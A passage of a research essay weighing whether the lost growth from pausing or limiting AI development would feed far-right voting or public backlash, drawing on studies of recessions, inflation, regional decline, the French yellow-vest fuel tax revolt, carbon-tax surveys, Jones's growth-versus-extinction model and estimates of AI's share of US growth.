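| Estimate | Gain per point of lost growth | Gain if growth falls from 2% to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth over five years | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Growth over the last half-year | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Five-year average, oil-price method | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| Two-year average, oil-price method | 0.33 | 0.5 |
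| Last half-year, oil-price method | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| Last half-year, oil-price method, more equal countries | 0.89 | 1.3 |
| 2010 draft | about 1 | 1.5 |

The higher estimates run from about 0.3 to about 1, which gives a gain of 0.45 to 1.5 points. The lower estimates are at least as well supported. They also raise a problem for Friedman's argument, because the effect shrinks when growth is averaged over a longer period. If stagnation gradually reduces people's tolerance, five bad years should reduce it more than six bad months.

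### How much of the AfD's rise could this explain?

Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, doubled its share of the vote in the federal election of February 2025, from about 10% to about 21%. A fall in growth from 2% to 0.5% would account for 4% to 14% of that rise. Even if each percentage point of lost growth added one point to the party's vote share, growth would have had to fall by more than ten points to explain the whole rise.

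Part of the gap may come from measuring the effect in percentage points. The extreme right averaged 1.6% in the Eurobarometer data, so a gain of 0.45 points was more than a quarter of its support. If slow growth multiplies a party's support instead of adding a fixed number of points, the same slowdown would have given the AfD about 3 extra points at the lower estimate and nearly 10 at the higher one. The higher estimate comes from the abandoned draft, so 3 is the better guess. Most of the rise would still be due to other causes, such as immigration or the cost of living.

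A limit on AI that lowered a country's growth by a percentage point or two would therefore be unlikely to bring an extreme party to power by itself. It could still have a smaller political effect. Brückner and Grüner point out that even a modest rise in support for extreme parties may lead governing parties to change their platforms.

Unlike the Eurobarometer, which records what people say they will do, *Political extremism and economic activity* (Rao, Raschky and Tombazos, 2018) uses actual votes, from 218 regions of 16 European countries between 1990 and 2016. The study uses world mineral prices as an instrument for regional output, because they affect incomes more in regions with mines. A 1% fall in a region's output per person raised the far-right vote by 0.48 points and had no clear effect on the far-left vote. Without the instrument, the far-right effect almost disappeared. Rao and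 colleagues attribute this to immigration, which can raise both output and the far-right vote and so hide the link. That is plausible, but it means the finding depends on mining regions being representative of the rest of Europe.

Their forecast did badly. They calculated that if Europe kept growing at 2% to 3% a year, far-right parties would lose 1 to 1.5 percentage points annually, other things being equal, and some would drop out of parliament. They listed Italy's Lega Nord, at about 4%, among the parties close to the threshold, but it had won about 17% in March 2018, two months before the article appeared.

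Both studies filter out anything that affected all of Europe at the same time. They can therefore show that the far right gains votes where the economy does worse than elsewhere, but not what would happen if growth slowed everywhere, as it might under a worldwide pause in AI development.

### Inflation and disappointed expectations

Higher oil prices also raise the cost of living, so Brueckner and Gruener's oil-price estimates may partly reflect anger about prices. Federle, Mohr and Schularick (2024), in *Inflation Surprises and Election Outcomes*, studied prices directly, using 365 elections in 18 advanced economies between 1948 and 2023. They measured the combined vote for extremist, anti-system and populist parties on the left and right.

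They defined an inflation surprise as the difference between actual inflation and the rate forecasters had expected a year earlier. For each election, they added up the surprises since the previous one, leaving out the election year. They also controlled for inflation itself, growth and financial crises. Ten points of unexpected inflation raised the radical vote by 1.7 points, or about 15%. They estimated that a financial crisis raised it by about as much, 1.6 points.

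The effect depended on wages. When real wages (wages after inflation) had grown more slowly than was normal for the country, each point of unexpected inflation added 0.28 points to the radical vote. When they had grown at least as fast as normal, the estimate was 0.13 and not statistically significant. Unexpected inflation also brought more demonstrations only when real wages lagged. Federle and colleagues conclude that lost purchasing power drives the protest vote. This is a sensible reading, but the two estimates are imprecise enough that the difference between them could be due to chance. Real wages can also grow more slowly than normal without falling, so slow wage growth does not always mean lost purchasing power.

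They also found that each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast added 0.24 points to the radical vote, even after controlling for actual growth, though the evidence for this is weaker than for inflation. This matters for AI because growth forecasts may soon include large gains from it. If forecasters expected 5% growth and a sudden pause in AI development held it to 2%, people's incomes would still be rising, but the three-point shortfall would imply about 0.7 points more for radical parties. Forecasters would then lower their forecasts, so the surprise would not recur each year.

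Voters may not share the forecasters' expectations. When real wages kept up, disappointing growth had no clear effect on votes, so a pause that left wages growing at their usual pace might provoke little reaction. Politicians could be in more danger if they promised an AI boom and failed to deliver it.

### Stagnation or falling behind

A country can grow while many of its regions fall further behind its richest one. In *Falling behind whom?*, Schraff and Pontusson (2023) tried to separate national growth from these regional gaps, using election results from 1,195 regions of the European Union between 1990 and 2018. They studied right-wing populist parties, meaning parties that are both populist and far right.

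In the older and richer member states, the gap between a region and its country's richest region mattered most for the right-wing populist vote. Schraff and Pontusson measured this gap as the richest region's output per person divided by the region's own. When the gap widened by one standard deviation, the right-wing populist vote rose by about 3 points. For a given gap, these parties did better where output per person had risen, so stagnation did not seem to help them.

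In the southern and eastern member states, a region's gap with the richest region in its own country made no clear difference, but a widening of one standard deviation in its gap with the rich core of the Union added about 0.7 points. Schraff and Pontusson think voters compare themselves with whoever is visibly ahead, which may be Stockholm for voters elsewhere in Sweden and Germany or Austria for voters in Hungary.

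The gap and growth can't be cleanly separated because a region's own output is part of both measures, so Schraff and Pontusson advise against reading much into the growth estimate. Output per person can also be a poor guide to living standards in a small region, because commuters add to its output without living there. Still, their result suggests that Brueckner and Gruener, who compared countries, and Rao and colleagues, who compared regions, may have measured the effect of resentment at falling behind others rather than of slow growth itself.

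If gaps between regions drive votes for the far right, AI could increase those votes by speeding up growth. A boom that enriched a few cities would widen the gaps that Schraff and Pontusson measured, even if every region grew. A limit on AI that slowed the boom might then reduce resentment, which is the opposite of what Friedman's theory implies.

Relative decline can also affect politics long after it happens. *Long‐term decline of regions and the rise of populism* links high populist votes in Germany to declines that began before today's residents were born, and gives a large role to the collective memory of past prosperity. Dorn, Gstrein and Neumeier (2024) report in a review of the evidence, *Economic Causes for the Rise of Populist and Nationalist Movements*, that radical parties are more popular among all income groups in Germany's disadvantaged regions.

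Decline explains support for the radical right in some countries but not others. *Testing the Left-Behind Narrative Across Countries*, by Enggist and Oesch, analysed the Brexit referendum and Donald Trump's victory in 2016, the French presidential election of 2017, and Giorgia Meloni's success in Italy in 2022. It measured decline by changes in median income, population and the local labour market. The "left-behind" account fitted Brexit and the vote for Marine Le Pen. It worked less well in the United States, where Trump did best in poor counties that were catching up. It failed completely in Italy, where the radical right did well in wealthy provinces whose economies were improving.

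These are correlations between places, so they do not show why any individual voted a certain way. But they make it risky to apply an average effect from 16 countries to a particular country, because an estimate that is accurate for France could have the wrong sign for Italy.

### Regional spending and the AfD

If people vote for the far right because their region is falling behind, government investment there might reduce that support. *Can Regional Policy Stabilize Structural Transformation?* (Heddesheimer, Hilbig and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Germany, where the federal government has coordinated more than 20 regional funding programmes since 2020. The programmes pay for broadband, business parks, training centres and grants to firms, among other things.

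The money goes mostly to struggling regions where the AfD is already strong, so simply comparing regions would make it look as if funding caused AfD votes. The researchers instead measured how much the AfD's vote rose between the 2017 or 2018 state elections and the next ones, held in Lower Saxony in 2022 and in Bavaria and Hesse in 2023. Within each state, they tested whether it rose less in counties that received more money in 2022, after allowing for differences in the counties' economies.

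An extra €100 of infrastructure spending per resident was associated with a rise in votes for extreme parties that was about 0.6 points smaller. In counties with many jobs in polluting industries, which are expected to lose jobs as Germany cuts emissions, the difference was about 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.49. In counties with few such jobs, there was no clear effect. Grants to businesses had no statistically significant effect overall, and neither did spending on civil society and democracy projects.

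Social Europe's *Targeted Infrastructure Spending Slows AfD Gains In Germany’s Industrial Heartlands* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, compares Cham in Bavaria with Dillingen an der Donau, the most similar district. Cham received €281 per resident, and the AfD's vote there rose by 4.9 points between 2018 and 2023. In Dillingen, it rose by 7.8 points. The researchers think visible projects persuade people that the state can still do something for their area. That would explain why broadband seems to work better than grants to firms, which few residents notice. It would also mean that spending can change votes before it has much effect on growth.

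Compensating people who lose out may also sometimes keep them from turning to extreme parties, which is relevant to proposals to help workers harmed by AI. Dorn and colleagues describe a study of Milan's ban on high-pollution cars. Affected drivers became more likely to support the right-wing populist Lega, but those who received compensation did not.

The German effects are small next to the AfD's gains. The median county received about €15 per resident for infrastructure, which at the average rate implies a difference of less than 0.1 percentage points in the AfD's vote share. Spending €100 on every resident of Germany would cost over €8 billion and, if the estimate held nationwide, lower that share by about 0.6 points. The researchers acknowledge that the party gained ground regardless of funding levels and that regional policy will not reverse its rise.

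The evidence is also thin. Heddesheimer and colleagues had funding data for only one year, and some of the 2022 money may have arrived after Lower Saxony voted that October. Many of the programmes are older than the system that now coordinates them, so the earlier elections cannot be used to see how people vote without funding. All three states are in the west, while the AfD is strongest in the east. The study also tested 15 programmes separately, and one that funds community centres for people of all ages appeared to raise the AfD's vote by 0.27 points. Community centres are unlikely to turn people towards the far right, so this result is probably a fluke, and some of the other programme results may be too.

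## The French fuel tax revolt and support for climate policy in recessions

If stagnant societies reject limits that cost them money, support for climate policy should fall in hard times. Democracies that depend on growth have tried for decades to limit fossil fuels, so researchers have been able to survey voters about a costly limit in good years and bad ones. In France, they could also study what happened when the government kept raising fuel taxes until people protested in the streets.

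### Climate concern in recessions

Scepticism about climate change rose across the Western world around the Great Recession of 2008 and 2009. In *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, Kahn and Kotchen (2011) found that when unemployment rose in an American state, Google searches for "global warming" there fell. In survey data, higher unemployment was associated with less belief in global warming and less concern about it.

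Meyer (2022), in *Do economic conditions affect climate change beliefs and support for climate action*, followed the same Americans through the years after the recession. Each extra percentage point of local unemployment made people in the labour force three to five points less likely to believe that climate change is real and requires action. If the effect held in a recession that raised unemployment by four points everywhere, the share of workers who believe this would fall by 12 to 20 points. Because the measure combines belief in climate change with support for action, a worker who still believed in climate change but wanted to delay action would count towards the fall.

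Other researchers found no such effect. Kenny, in *The role of economic perceptions in influencing views on climate change*, reviews the dispute and points out that scepticism began to rise before the recession started, while Republicans and Democrats were moving apart on the issue. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz interviewed the same Americans in 2008 and 2011 and found that neither their state's economy nor economic harm to their own household affected their belief in global warming. The findings may differ partly because the researchers looked at different groups of people. Meyer found the effect mainly among people who were working or looking for work, and an average over everyone includes retired people and students, who have less to fear from unemployment.

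Kenny ran an experiment on 1,751 British adults in December 2015. Half rated the economy before answering questions about climate change, and half rated it afterwards. The order did not affect whether people thought humans were causing climate change, but it did affect support for urgent action. When the economic question came first, people who did not think the economy was doing well were less likely to want urgent action than people who did.

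The experiment has weaknesses. One answer option on climate action mentioned harm to "our standard of living", which may have suggested the trade-off to people. Kenny also left out the 6% who rated the economy "very bad", the group the theory is most about, because their answers followed an odd pattern and chance had put all the Green voters among them in one half of the experiment. In an earlier experiment that Kenny describes, Kachi, Bernauer and Gampfer gave people facts that made the economy look good or bad, and support for climate policy did not change. This is weak evidence against an effect, because few people revise their view of the economy after reading a paragraph in a survey.

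Hard times probably affect the urgency people attach to climate change more than their belief in it. *Understanding Climate Change Saliency Amidst Economic Hardship* (2025), which uses American surveys from 2019, 2022 and 2024, links personal financial hardship to lower salience, or how much an issue matters to people compared with others. Other concerns can also push climate change down the list. Clean Energy Wire reports an Ipsos survey in which economic hardship led climate change by 12 points as a top concern in 2022. By 2025, war ranked first, 16 points ahead of climate change in the same countries.

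Most of this research is about unemployment rather than slow growth. An economy can grow at half a percent a year for a decade while nearly everybody who wants a job has one. So even if Meyer's estimate is right, a limit on AI that slowed growth without raising unemployment might not lose public support.

### A tax on fuel and a revolt at the roundabouts

France introduced a carbon tax on fossil fuels in 2014, at €7 per tonne of carbon dioxide. By 2018 it had reached €44.60, and the government planned to raise it to €86.20 by 2022. That increase would have added roughly 9 cents to a litre of petrol and 11 cents to a litre of diesel. Someone who burned 1,500 litres of diesel a year would have paid about €160 more in 2022 than in 2018.

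Poorer households generally spend a larger share of their income on energy, so a carbon tax takes proportionally more from them unless the government returns the money. The French government kept most of it for the budget. The tax also burdened people who had to drive to work. According to the Paris School of Economics paper *What climate policies do the French support?*, many people in the countryside see such measures as punishment because they lack alternatives to fossil fuels.

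In November 2018, when fuel prices were already high, a petition against them attracted a massive following. Hundreds of thousands of people put on the yellow safety vests that French drivers keep in their cars. They gathered every day at roundabouts and motorway tolls, and marched in Paris on Saturdays. They also complained about the cost of living and about French elites and institutions, so the movement shared many of populism's defining features. By the end of the year the government had abandoned the planned fuel tax increases, freezing the tax at its 2018 level.

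France's economy was growing in 2018, so the theory that people resist limits because growth has stopped does not explain the timing of the revolt very well. The protesters objected to a particular cost, which they thought fell on the wrong people.

### Returning the money

Economists' standard answer to this objection is to share out the revenue equally. Rich households burn more fuel than poor ones, so they pay more tax, but everyone receives the same payment. For *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, Douenne and Fabre (2020) surveyed 3,002 people in France about such a scheme in February and March 2019, while the protests were still going on. The scheme would raise the carbon tax by €50 per tonne and pay every adult €110 a year.

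A couple would receive €220, enough to cover the extra tax on about 1,700 litres of diesel. If they heated their home with electricity, which the tax exempts, they would lose money only if they drove a great deal. A couple in a village who burned 2,500 litres would pay €325 and be €105 worse off, before any tax on heating fuel. A couple in Paris with the same income, electric heating and no car would keep the whole €220. Douenne argues that such differences between households on similar incomes raise concerns about fairness even when the scheme favours the poor overall.

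Using official data on household spending, Douenne and Fabre calculated that 70% of households would gain from the scheme. Only 14% of respondents thought theirs would, while 64% expected to lose and 22% expected no difference. Adjusted for household size, the average household would have gained €24 a year, but respondents expected on average to lose €89. Just 10% approved of the scheme and 70% rejected it.

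Respondents' guesses about how fuel use responds to price were close to economists' estimates, so they had not simply assumed that nobody would drive less. They were just as pessimistic about the scheme's other effects. Only 19% thought it would benefit the poorest households, and only 17% thought it would reduce pollution and fight climate change.

The researchers then told many of the respondents whether their household was predicted to gain or lose, based on their answers about their home, heating and driving. They also told these respondents that the method had been right five times out of six when tested on other households. The table gives the share of each group who agreed with the prediction afterwards.

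| What the respondent first expected | Agreed when told they would gain | Agreed when told they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| To gain | 79% | 82% |
| No difference | 22% | 45% |
| To lose | 12% | 94% |

When the researchers contradicted them, most people who expected to lose still expected to, while 82% of those who expected to gain changed their minds. (Few respondents were in the second group, so the true figure could be anywhere from 65% to 91%.) The pattern was much the same among households with so much to gain or lose that the researchers' prediction was right 99% of the time, so respondents' knowledge of their own finances probably doesn't explain it.

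Other facts were little more persuasive. Telling people that scientists agree a carbon tax reduces pollution raised belief in its effectiveness by about 5 points. Telling them that the scheme would help the poor and cost the rich had no effect on average, but those who had most misjudged their own gains became more likely to think it would hurt the poor.

Douenne and Fabre attribute much of this to motivated reasoning, in which people who already dislike the tax find reasons to dismiss evidence in its favour. Opponents of the scheme and supporters of the yellow vests were the least willing to accept good news, and prior opinion had a stronger effect among the better educated. Their explanation is persuasive, but distrust could account for a good part of the result, as they acknowledge. The survey presented the scheme as one the government was studying. That government had spent most of the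 revenue from the real tax on other things, so it was not unreasonable to doubt that the €110 would ever arrive.

Beliefs also affected support. In one test, Douenne and Fabre restricted the payment to people below an income threshold and varied the threshold at random, so that some people qualified and others on similar incomes did not. Believing they would not lose financially made respondents about 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax, and believing the tax would work added about 40 points. The researchers estimate that approval could reach 90% if everyone held correct beliefs about the scheme, but their survey suggests that hardly anyone can be persuaded to adopt those beliefs.

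In other surveys, taken before and after the protests, about half of the French public accepted the idea of a higher carbon tax, though these surveys did not specify the increase. The revolt may have turned people against a fairer version of the tax that had set it off. If a government begins with an unfair limit and offers compensation later, people may not believe the offer.

### What people ask about a climate policy

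To find out whether the French were unusual, Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 40,000 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022 for *Fighting Climate Change*. In every country at least three-quarters agreed that climate change was an important problem, but respondents disagreed about what to do. The researchers asked about a ban on combustion-engine cars, a programme of green infrastructure, and a carbon tax with equal cash payments. The tax had the support of 37% of respondents in the high-income countries and 28% in France. The French version was slightly more generous than the one in the 2019 survey. According to CAE, the French council of economic advisers, it would have charged €45 per tonne and paid each adult €160 a year.

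Three beliefs best predicted whether a person supported a policy. The belief that it would reduce emissions and pollution accounted for 24% of the variation in support, the belief that one's own household would lose for 15%, and the belief that poorer people would lose for 8%. Worry about climate change and the belief that the policy would be good for the economy each accounted for only about 4%.

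That last figure counts against the idea that voters judge limits by their effect on national growth. People seem to care much more about whether they or the poor will pay. The percentages are correlations, however, and the French survey showed that people adjust their beliefs about a policy to fit their opinion of it. Someone worried about growth might also express that worry by saying that her household would lose.

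The researchers tested the beliefs by showing videos to randomly chosen respondents. One video, two to three minutes long, described the damage climate change would do in the viewer's country. It made people more worried, and more willing to sign a petition and give money to fight deforestation, but it changed none of the three beliefs and barely changed support for the policies. A five-minute video explained how the policies worked, what they would cost and who would gain, and it changed all three beliefs. The share of people who thought the poor would gain from the carbon tax rose from 30% to 47%, and support for the tax increased in every country except Mexico. In Germany, support rose by about 15 percentage points from 27%.

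This looks much more hopeful than the French result. A video that shows why a scheme helps the poor may persuade people better than a sentence that asserts it, and this survey did not take place during a revolt. But the researchers measured support in the same survey that showed the video, before any opponent could reply. Douenne and Fabre cite research on referendums in Washington State, where support for a carbon tax fell substantially once campaigning began. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe a less encouraging study of Canada and Switzerland, which already return carbon tax revenue to households. People in both countries underestimated how much they received. Telling them the true amount had very little effect in Switzerland and reduced support in Canada, especially among Conservative voters.

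People also preferred some bans to charges. In high-income countries, 60% wanted to ban polluting cars from city centres. In the European countries where the question was asked, a general ban on combustion-engine cars was more popular than a €10,000 or even €100,000 penalty for buying one. The researchers suggest that people prefer a ban because it applies to everyone and doesn't let the rich pay to keep polluting.

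### Visible costs and growth that never arrives

A driver sees the fuel tax each time she fills the tank, and she can work out what it costs her in a year. Most of the cost of limiting AI would be lost growth. Suppose a limit reduced everyone's income growth from 3% to 2% a year. After one year, someone earning €25,000 would have €250 less than she would have had without the limit. After ten years, the gap would be more than €3,100 a year, about twenty times what the French tax increase would have cost the driver with 1,500 litres of diesel. But she would never receive a bill for the loss, and her income would still have risen by more than a fifth.

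Douenne and Fabre found that the French preferred regulations, subsidies and public investment to taxes. They think people favour policies whose costs they notice least, even when the total cost is higher. A limit on AI could therefore cost people far more than the fuel tax and provoke less anger. That would help a government that wanted to limit AI, but it would also make a bad limit easier to adopt and keep.

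Forgone growth can become visible. If a rule takes away an AI system that people already use at work, they lose something they had, as drivers did under the fuel tax. If a country limits AI and its neighbours don't, its people may also see those neighbours get richer, and Schraff and Pontusson's results suggest that Europeans compare themselves with whoever is visibly ahead. Households can also pay for AI's growth rather than for limits on it, for example where data centres push up electricity bills.

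Compensating people for a pause in AI development would be harder than compensating them for a carbon tax. A carbon tax raises money that a government can hand back, and the French scheme would have left most households better off in cash. Because a pause raises no money, any payment to those who lose from it would have to come from other taxes, in an economy growing more slowly than it could have.

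The question of whether a policy works matters at least as much for AI. Douenne and Fabre calculated that their scheme would cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by 0.8% and the world's by 0.01%. They think respondents saw how little one country's tax could do and therefore called it ineffective. Voters could likewise call a national pause in AI ineffective if development moved abroad. In the 20-country survey, between 70% and 93% of people wanted climate policy set at the global level.

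The fuel tax fell first on ordinary drivers. AI limits are easier to defend as fair, because the burden of a pause would fall first on a few rich companies and their shareholders. People who like bans because the rich cannot buy their way out of them may like a pause for the same reason, unless they come to think it protects the leading companies.

The evidence on recessions is the hardest to apply to AI. Workers who lose their jobs in an ordinary recession don't usually blame fossil fuels, so climate policy looks like one more cost at a bad time. But if people blame AI for layoffs, the same fear of unemployment could increase their support for limiting it.

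## What a pause in AI would cost in lost growth

The cost of limiting AI depends mainly on how much growth AI would have produced. The Effective Altruism Forum writer who compared pausing AI to pausing electricity in 1880 expects AI to produce a great deal. Campaigners for a pause often say they favour technology and growth in general and make an exception only for AI. The writer thinks they will find this position harder to defend as AI's share of growth rises. The exception is small if AI produces a twentieth of all growth, but if AI produces nearly all of it, a person who makes that exception supports hardly any growth.

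The writer also rejects the usual reason for the exception, that AI could wipe out humanity, unlike almost every earlier technology. Farming destroyed whole hunter-gatherer cultures, whose members would have seen this as the end of the world. The writer regards future AI systems as beings whose lives matter too, and would accept the loss of the familiar world in return for progress. Few voters are likely to agree. For those who don't, AI's share of growth means that a pause would sacrifice more growth, but it doesn't show that a pause isn't worth it.

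The commenter who expected growth above 5% a year even without smarter AI replied that existing systems are already intelligent enough to do much manual work, and that what remains is mostly ordinary engineering, such as choosing which robots to mass-produce. The commenter expected robots to replace at least 10% of manual labour by 2030 even if a pause began by 2027. The writer was confident that this would not happen, with or without a pause. He or she conceded that robotics depends more on collecting data than on computing power, but pointed out that companies generate much of that data in computer simulations, which need chips.

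Part of this disagreement is about what a pause means. A rule against training more capable models would leave companies free to find new uses for the ones they have. A limit on the supply of chips would also make those uses more expensive, so it would reduce growth more.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, built a model of the trade-off between growth and extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of AI raises consumption at a rate g, but brings a probability δ that everyone dies. Society chooses the number of years, T, that maximises

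e^(−δT) · u(c₀ · e^(gT))

The first part is the chance that humanity survives. The second is the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from their new level of consumption, after starting at c₀. Death counts as zero utility. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors' consumption then stays constant forever.

One more year of AI is worth the risk until

u(c) / (c · u′(c)) = g / δ

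where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones starts from a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption. This number rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money.

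If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should stop when the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly people lose interest in extra money.

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The value of a year of life is 6 + ln(c/c₀), where c/c₀ is consumption relative to its starting level. This value reaches 10 when consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years at 10% growth a year. With a 1% risk of extinction each year, the chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction.

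Economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster than it does under logarithmic utility, which corresponds to a risk aversion of 1. If risk aversion is 2, the value of a year of life is 7c/c₀ − 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% chance of extinction.

The two cases differ so much because utility in the second can never exceed 7. People today already have 6, so even infinite wealth could make them only a sixth better off. Logarithmic utility, used in the first case, has no upper limit. Running AI for the best number of years raises expected wellbeing by about 12% in the first case and by only 1.4% in the second. If people are as averse to risk as the second case assumes, they would lose very little from a permanent ban on a technology that would have brought 10% growth, as long as the 1% risk is real.

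If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5. Because this is below 6, society should never start using AI, whichever kind of utility it has. The break-even risk is always a sixth of the growth that AI adds, so it is 1.7% a year if AI adds 10% growth but less than 0.2% if AI adds one percentage point. Jones says his risk figures are "completely made up", so the model can't be used to decide whether to pause. It does show that someone who expects modest growth from AI would have to believe the danger is tiny to oppose a pause.

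### Longer lives

Jones's second model adds dynamics. Society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If humanity survives, consumption grows at 10% a year instead of 2%, or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
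|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, infinite wealth hardly changes the answer, but longer lives change it greatly, because extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way as extra consumption. If Jones is right, the strongest argument against a long pause is that people would die of diseases AI could have cured, a loss that growth figures measure badly. The strength of that argument depends a lot on whether a pause would also stop medical research with narrower AI systems.

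Jones also points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble. With risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average would run the AI for more than 11 years, compared with 4.5 years for someone who consumes the average amount. This assumes that the poorer person's consumption would grow at 10% a year like everyone else's.

The model's main weakness for judging a pause is that society chooses how long to run AI but not when to start. Jones accepts that safety research might lower the risk and that waiting for it could be best. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the idea of a fixed risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he compares it to "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" and argues that the danger depends on how carefully companies build AI. If a few years of work could halve the risk, the delay might be worth more than the lost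 growth. An extension of Jones's model on the Effective Altruism Forum, *'The AI Dilemma'*, calculates when a pause is optimal. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code, and the new results favour a pause in some cases.

### Weeks, years or for ever

Anthropic, which makes Claude, provides an example of a very short delay. It postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei said the company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, and was not reacting to a particular incident (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company chose this delay itself, but a public rule could require the same thing.

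Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining barely slows AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. The pause may matter more for Anthropic's lead over its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Investors did not seem worried about lost growth, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

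Amodei also wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about one. During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

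The cost of a longer halt depends on how much growth AI would otherwise bring. Suppose the economy would grow at 2% a year without further progress in AI. The table shows how much lower average income would be at the end of each period than if AI had continued to advance.

| Growth with AI progress | All progress stops for six weeks | Five-year pause | Thirty years of a permanent ban |
|---|---|---|---|
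| 3% | 0.1% | 5% | 25% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 14% | 58% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 31% | 90% |

Anthropic's delay would cost far less than the losses in the second column, since only one company postponed one stage of its work. The five-year pause is expensive if AI would have brought very fast growth, but the loss is finite, whereas under a ban people would fall further behind every year. If growth resumed at 10% after the pause, people would reach each level of income about four years later than without it. At 3%, they would reach it less than two years later.

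The comparison with electricity is a much stronger argument against a ban than against a pause. If the world had paused electricity for five years in 1880, and all later growth had depended on it, people today would be at most five years behind. At 2% annual growth, that would make them about 9% poorer, which is a large loss but much smaller than the loss from never having electricity.

A pause might also cost less than the table suggests, because chips would keep improving while companies waited. When it ended, companies could immediately train much larger models and recover some of the lost growth. Many safety researchers would regard that as a danger, because capabilities would jump suddenly instead of improving gradually. Limiting chips as well would make the jump smaller but remove the chance to recover that growth. If governments found the pause hard to lift, its cost would gradually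 approach that of a ban.

Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, because he thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small. They disagree more about how much time safety needs than about how much growth a short delay would cost. Lifland thinks the delays that would cost little growth are too short to do much good.

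AI development could slow for a long time without people having to use less AI. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. In its example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. Businesses might find existing AI cheaper in the meantime, so growth could be faster at first. The lost growth would come later, because better models would be delayed.

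### How much growth comes from AI now

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that business investment rose at a rate of 12.7% and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%. Economists disagree widely about how much of the growth is due to AI.

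*AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth*, from the investment firm Apollo, gives a high estimate of AI investment's contribution over three quarters, at about 1.3 percentage points out of total growth of roughly 2%. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported an estimate of about one-third of growth. Goldman Sachs economists think the effect is far smaller, with AI spending of around $600 billion a year raising growth by only about 0.1 percentage points, according to a Taiwanese news service report, *高盛估AI支出僅拉抬美GDP約0.1百分點 成長效益恐在2027年趨緩* (方, 2026).

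Imports explain much of the gap. National output includes only what a country produces itself. If an American company spends $100 on servers and $80 of that goes to factories in Asia, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $80 and American output rises by $20. *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn on Econbrowser, found that in the third quarter investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips took away. Estimates that count only the investment therefore greatly exaggerate what the United States would lose if the investment stopped. Some of the loss would fall on the countries that make the chips.

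If AI companies built less, some of the money and labour would also go elsewhere, and some construction workers would build houses instead. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) describes businesses that cannot find construction workers, and finds that investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Housing investment fell at a 3.3% rate in the third quarter, which *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes to data centres crowding out home building.

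All these figures measure the effect of building AI rather than using it. AI's lasting contribution should appear in total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given labour and capital. Apollo's *No Signs of AI in the Productivity Data* finds no such effect so far. This could change quickly, since companies need time to reorganise their work around a new technology. But the 10% growth in Jones's model remains a forecast, and a pause today would mainly end an investment boom that Goldman Sachs expects to fade from early 2027 anyway.

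Baker thinks stock market gains are behind much of the growth in consumer spending, and warns that the economy is vulnerable if an AI bubble collapses. A pause that frightened investors could therefore cut spending within months, before anyone had missed out on a better model. People would notice falling pension savings and lost jobs immediately.

### Pensions and public debt

Governments have also made promises that are easier to keep when the economy grows. The ratio of public debt to national output changes according to

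next year's ratio = this year's ratio × (1 + r) / (1 + g) + primary deficit

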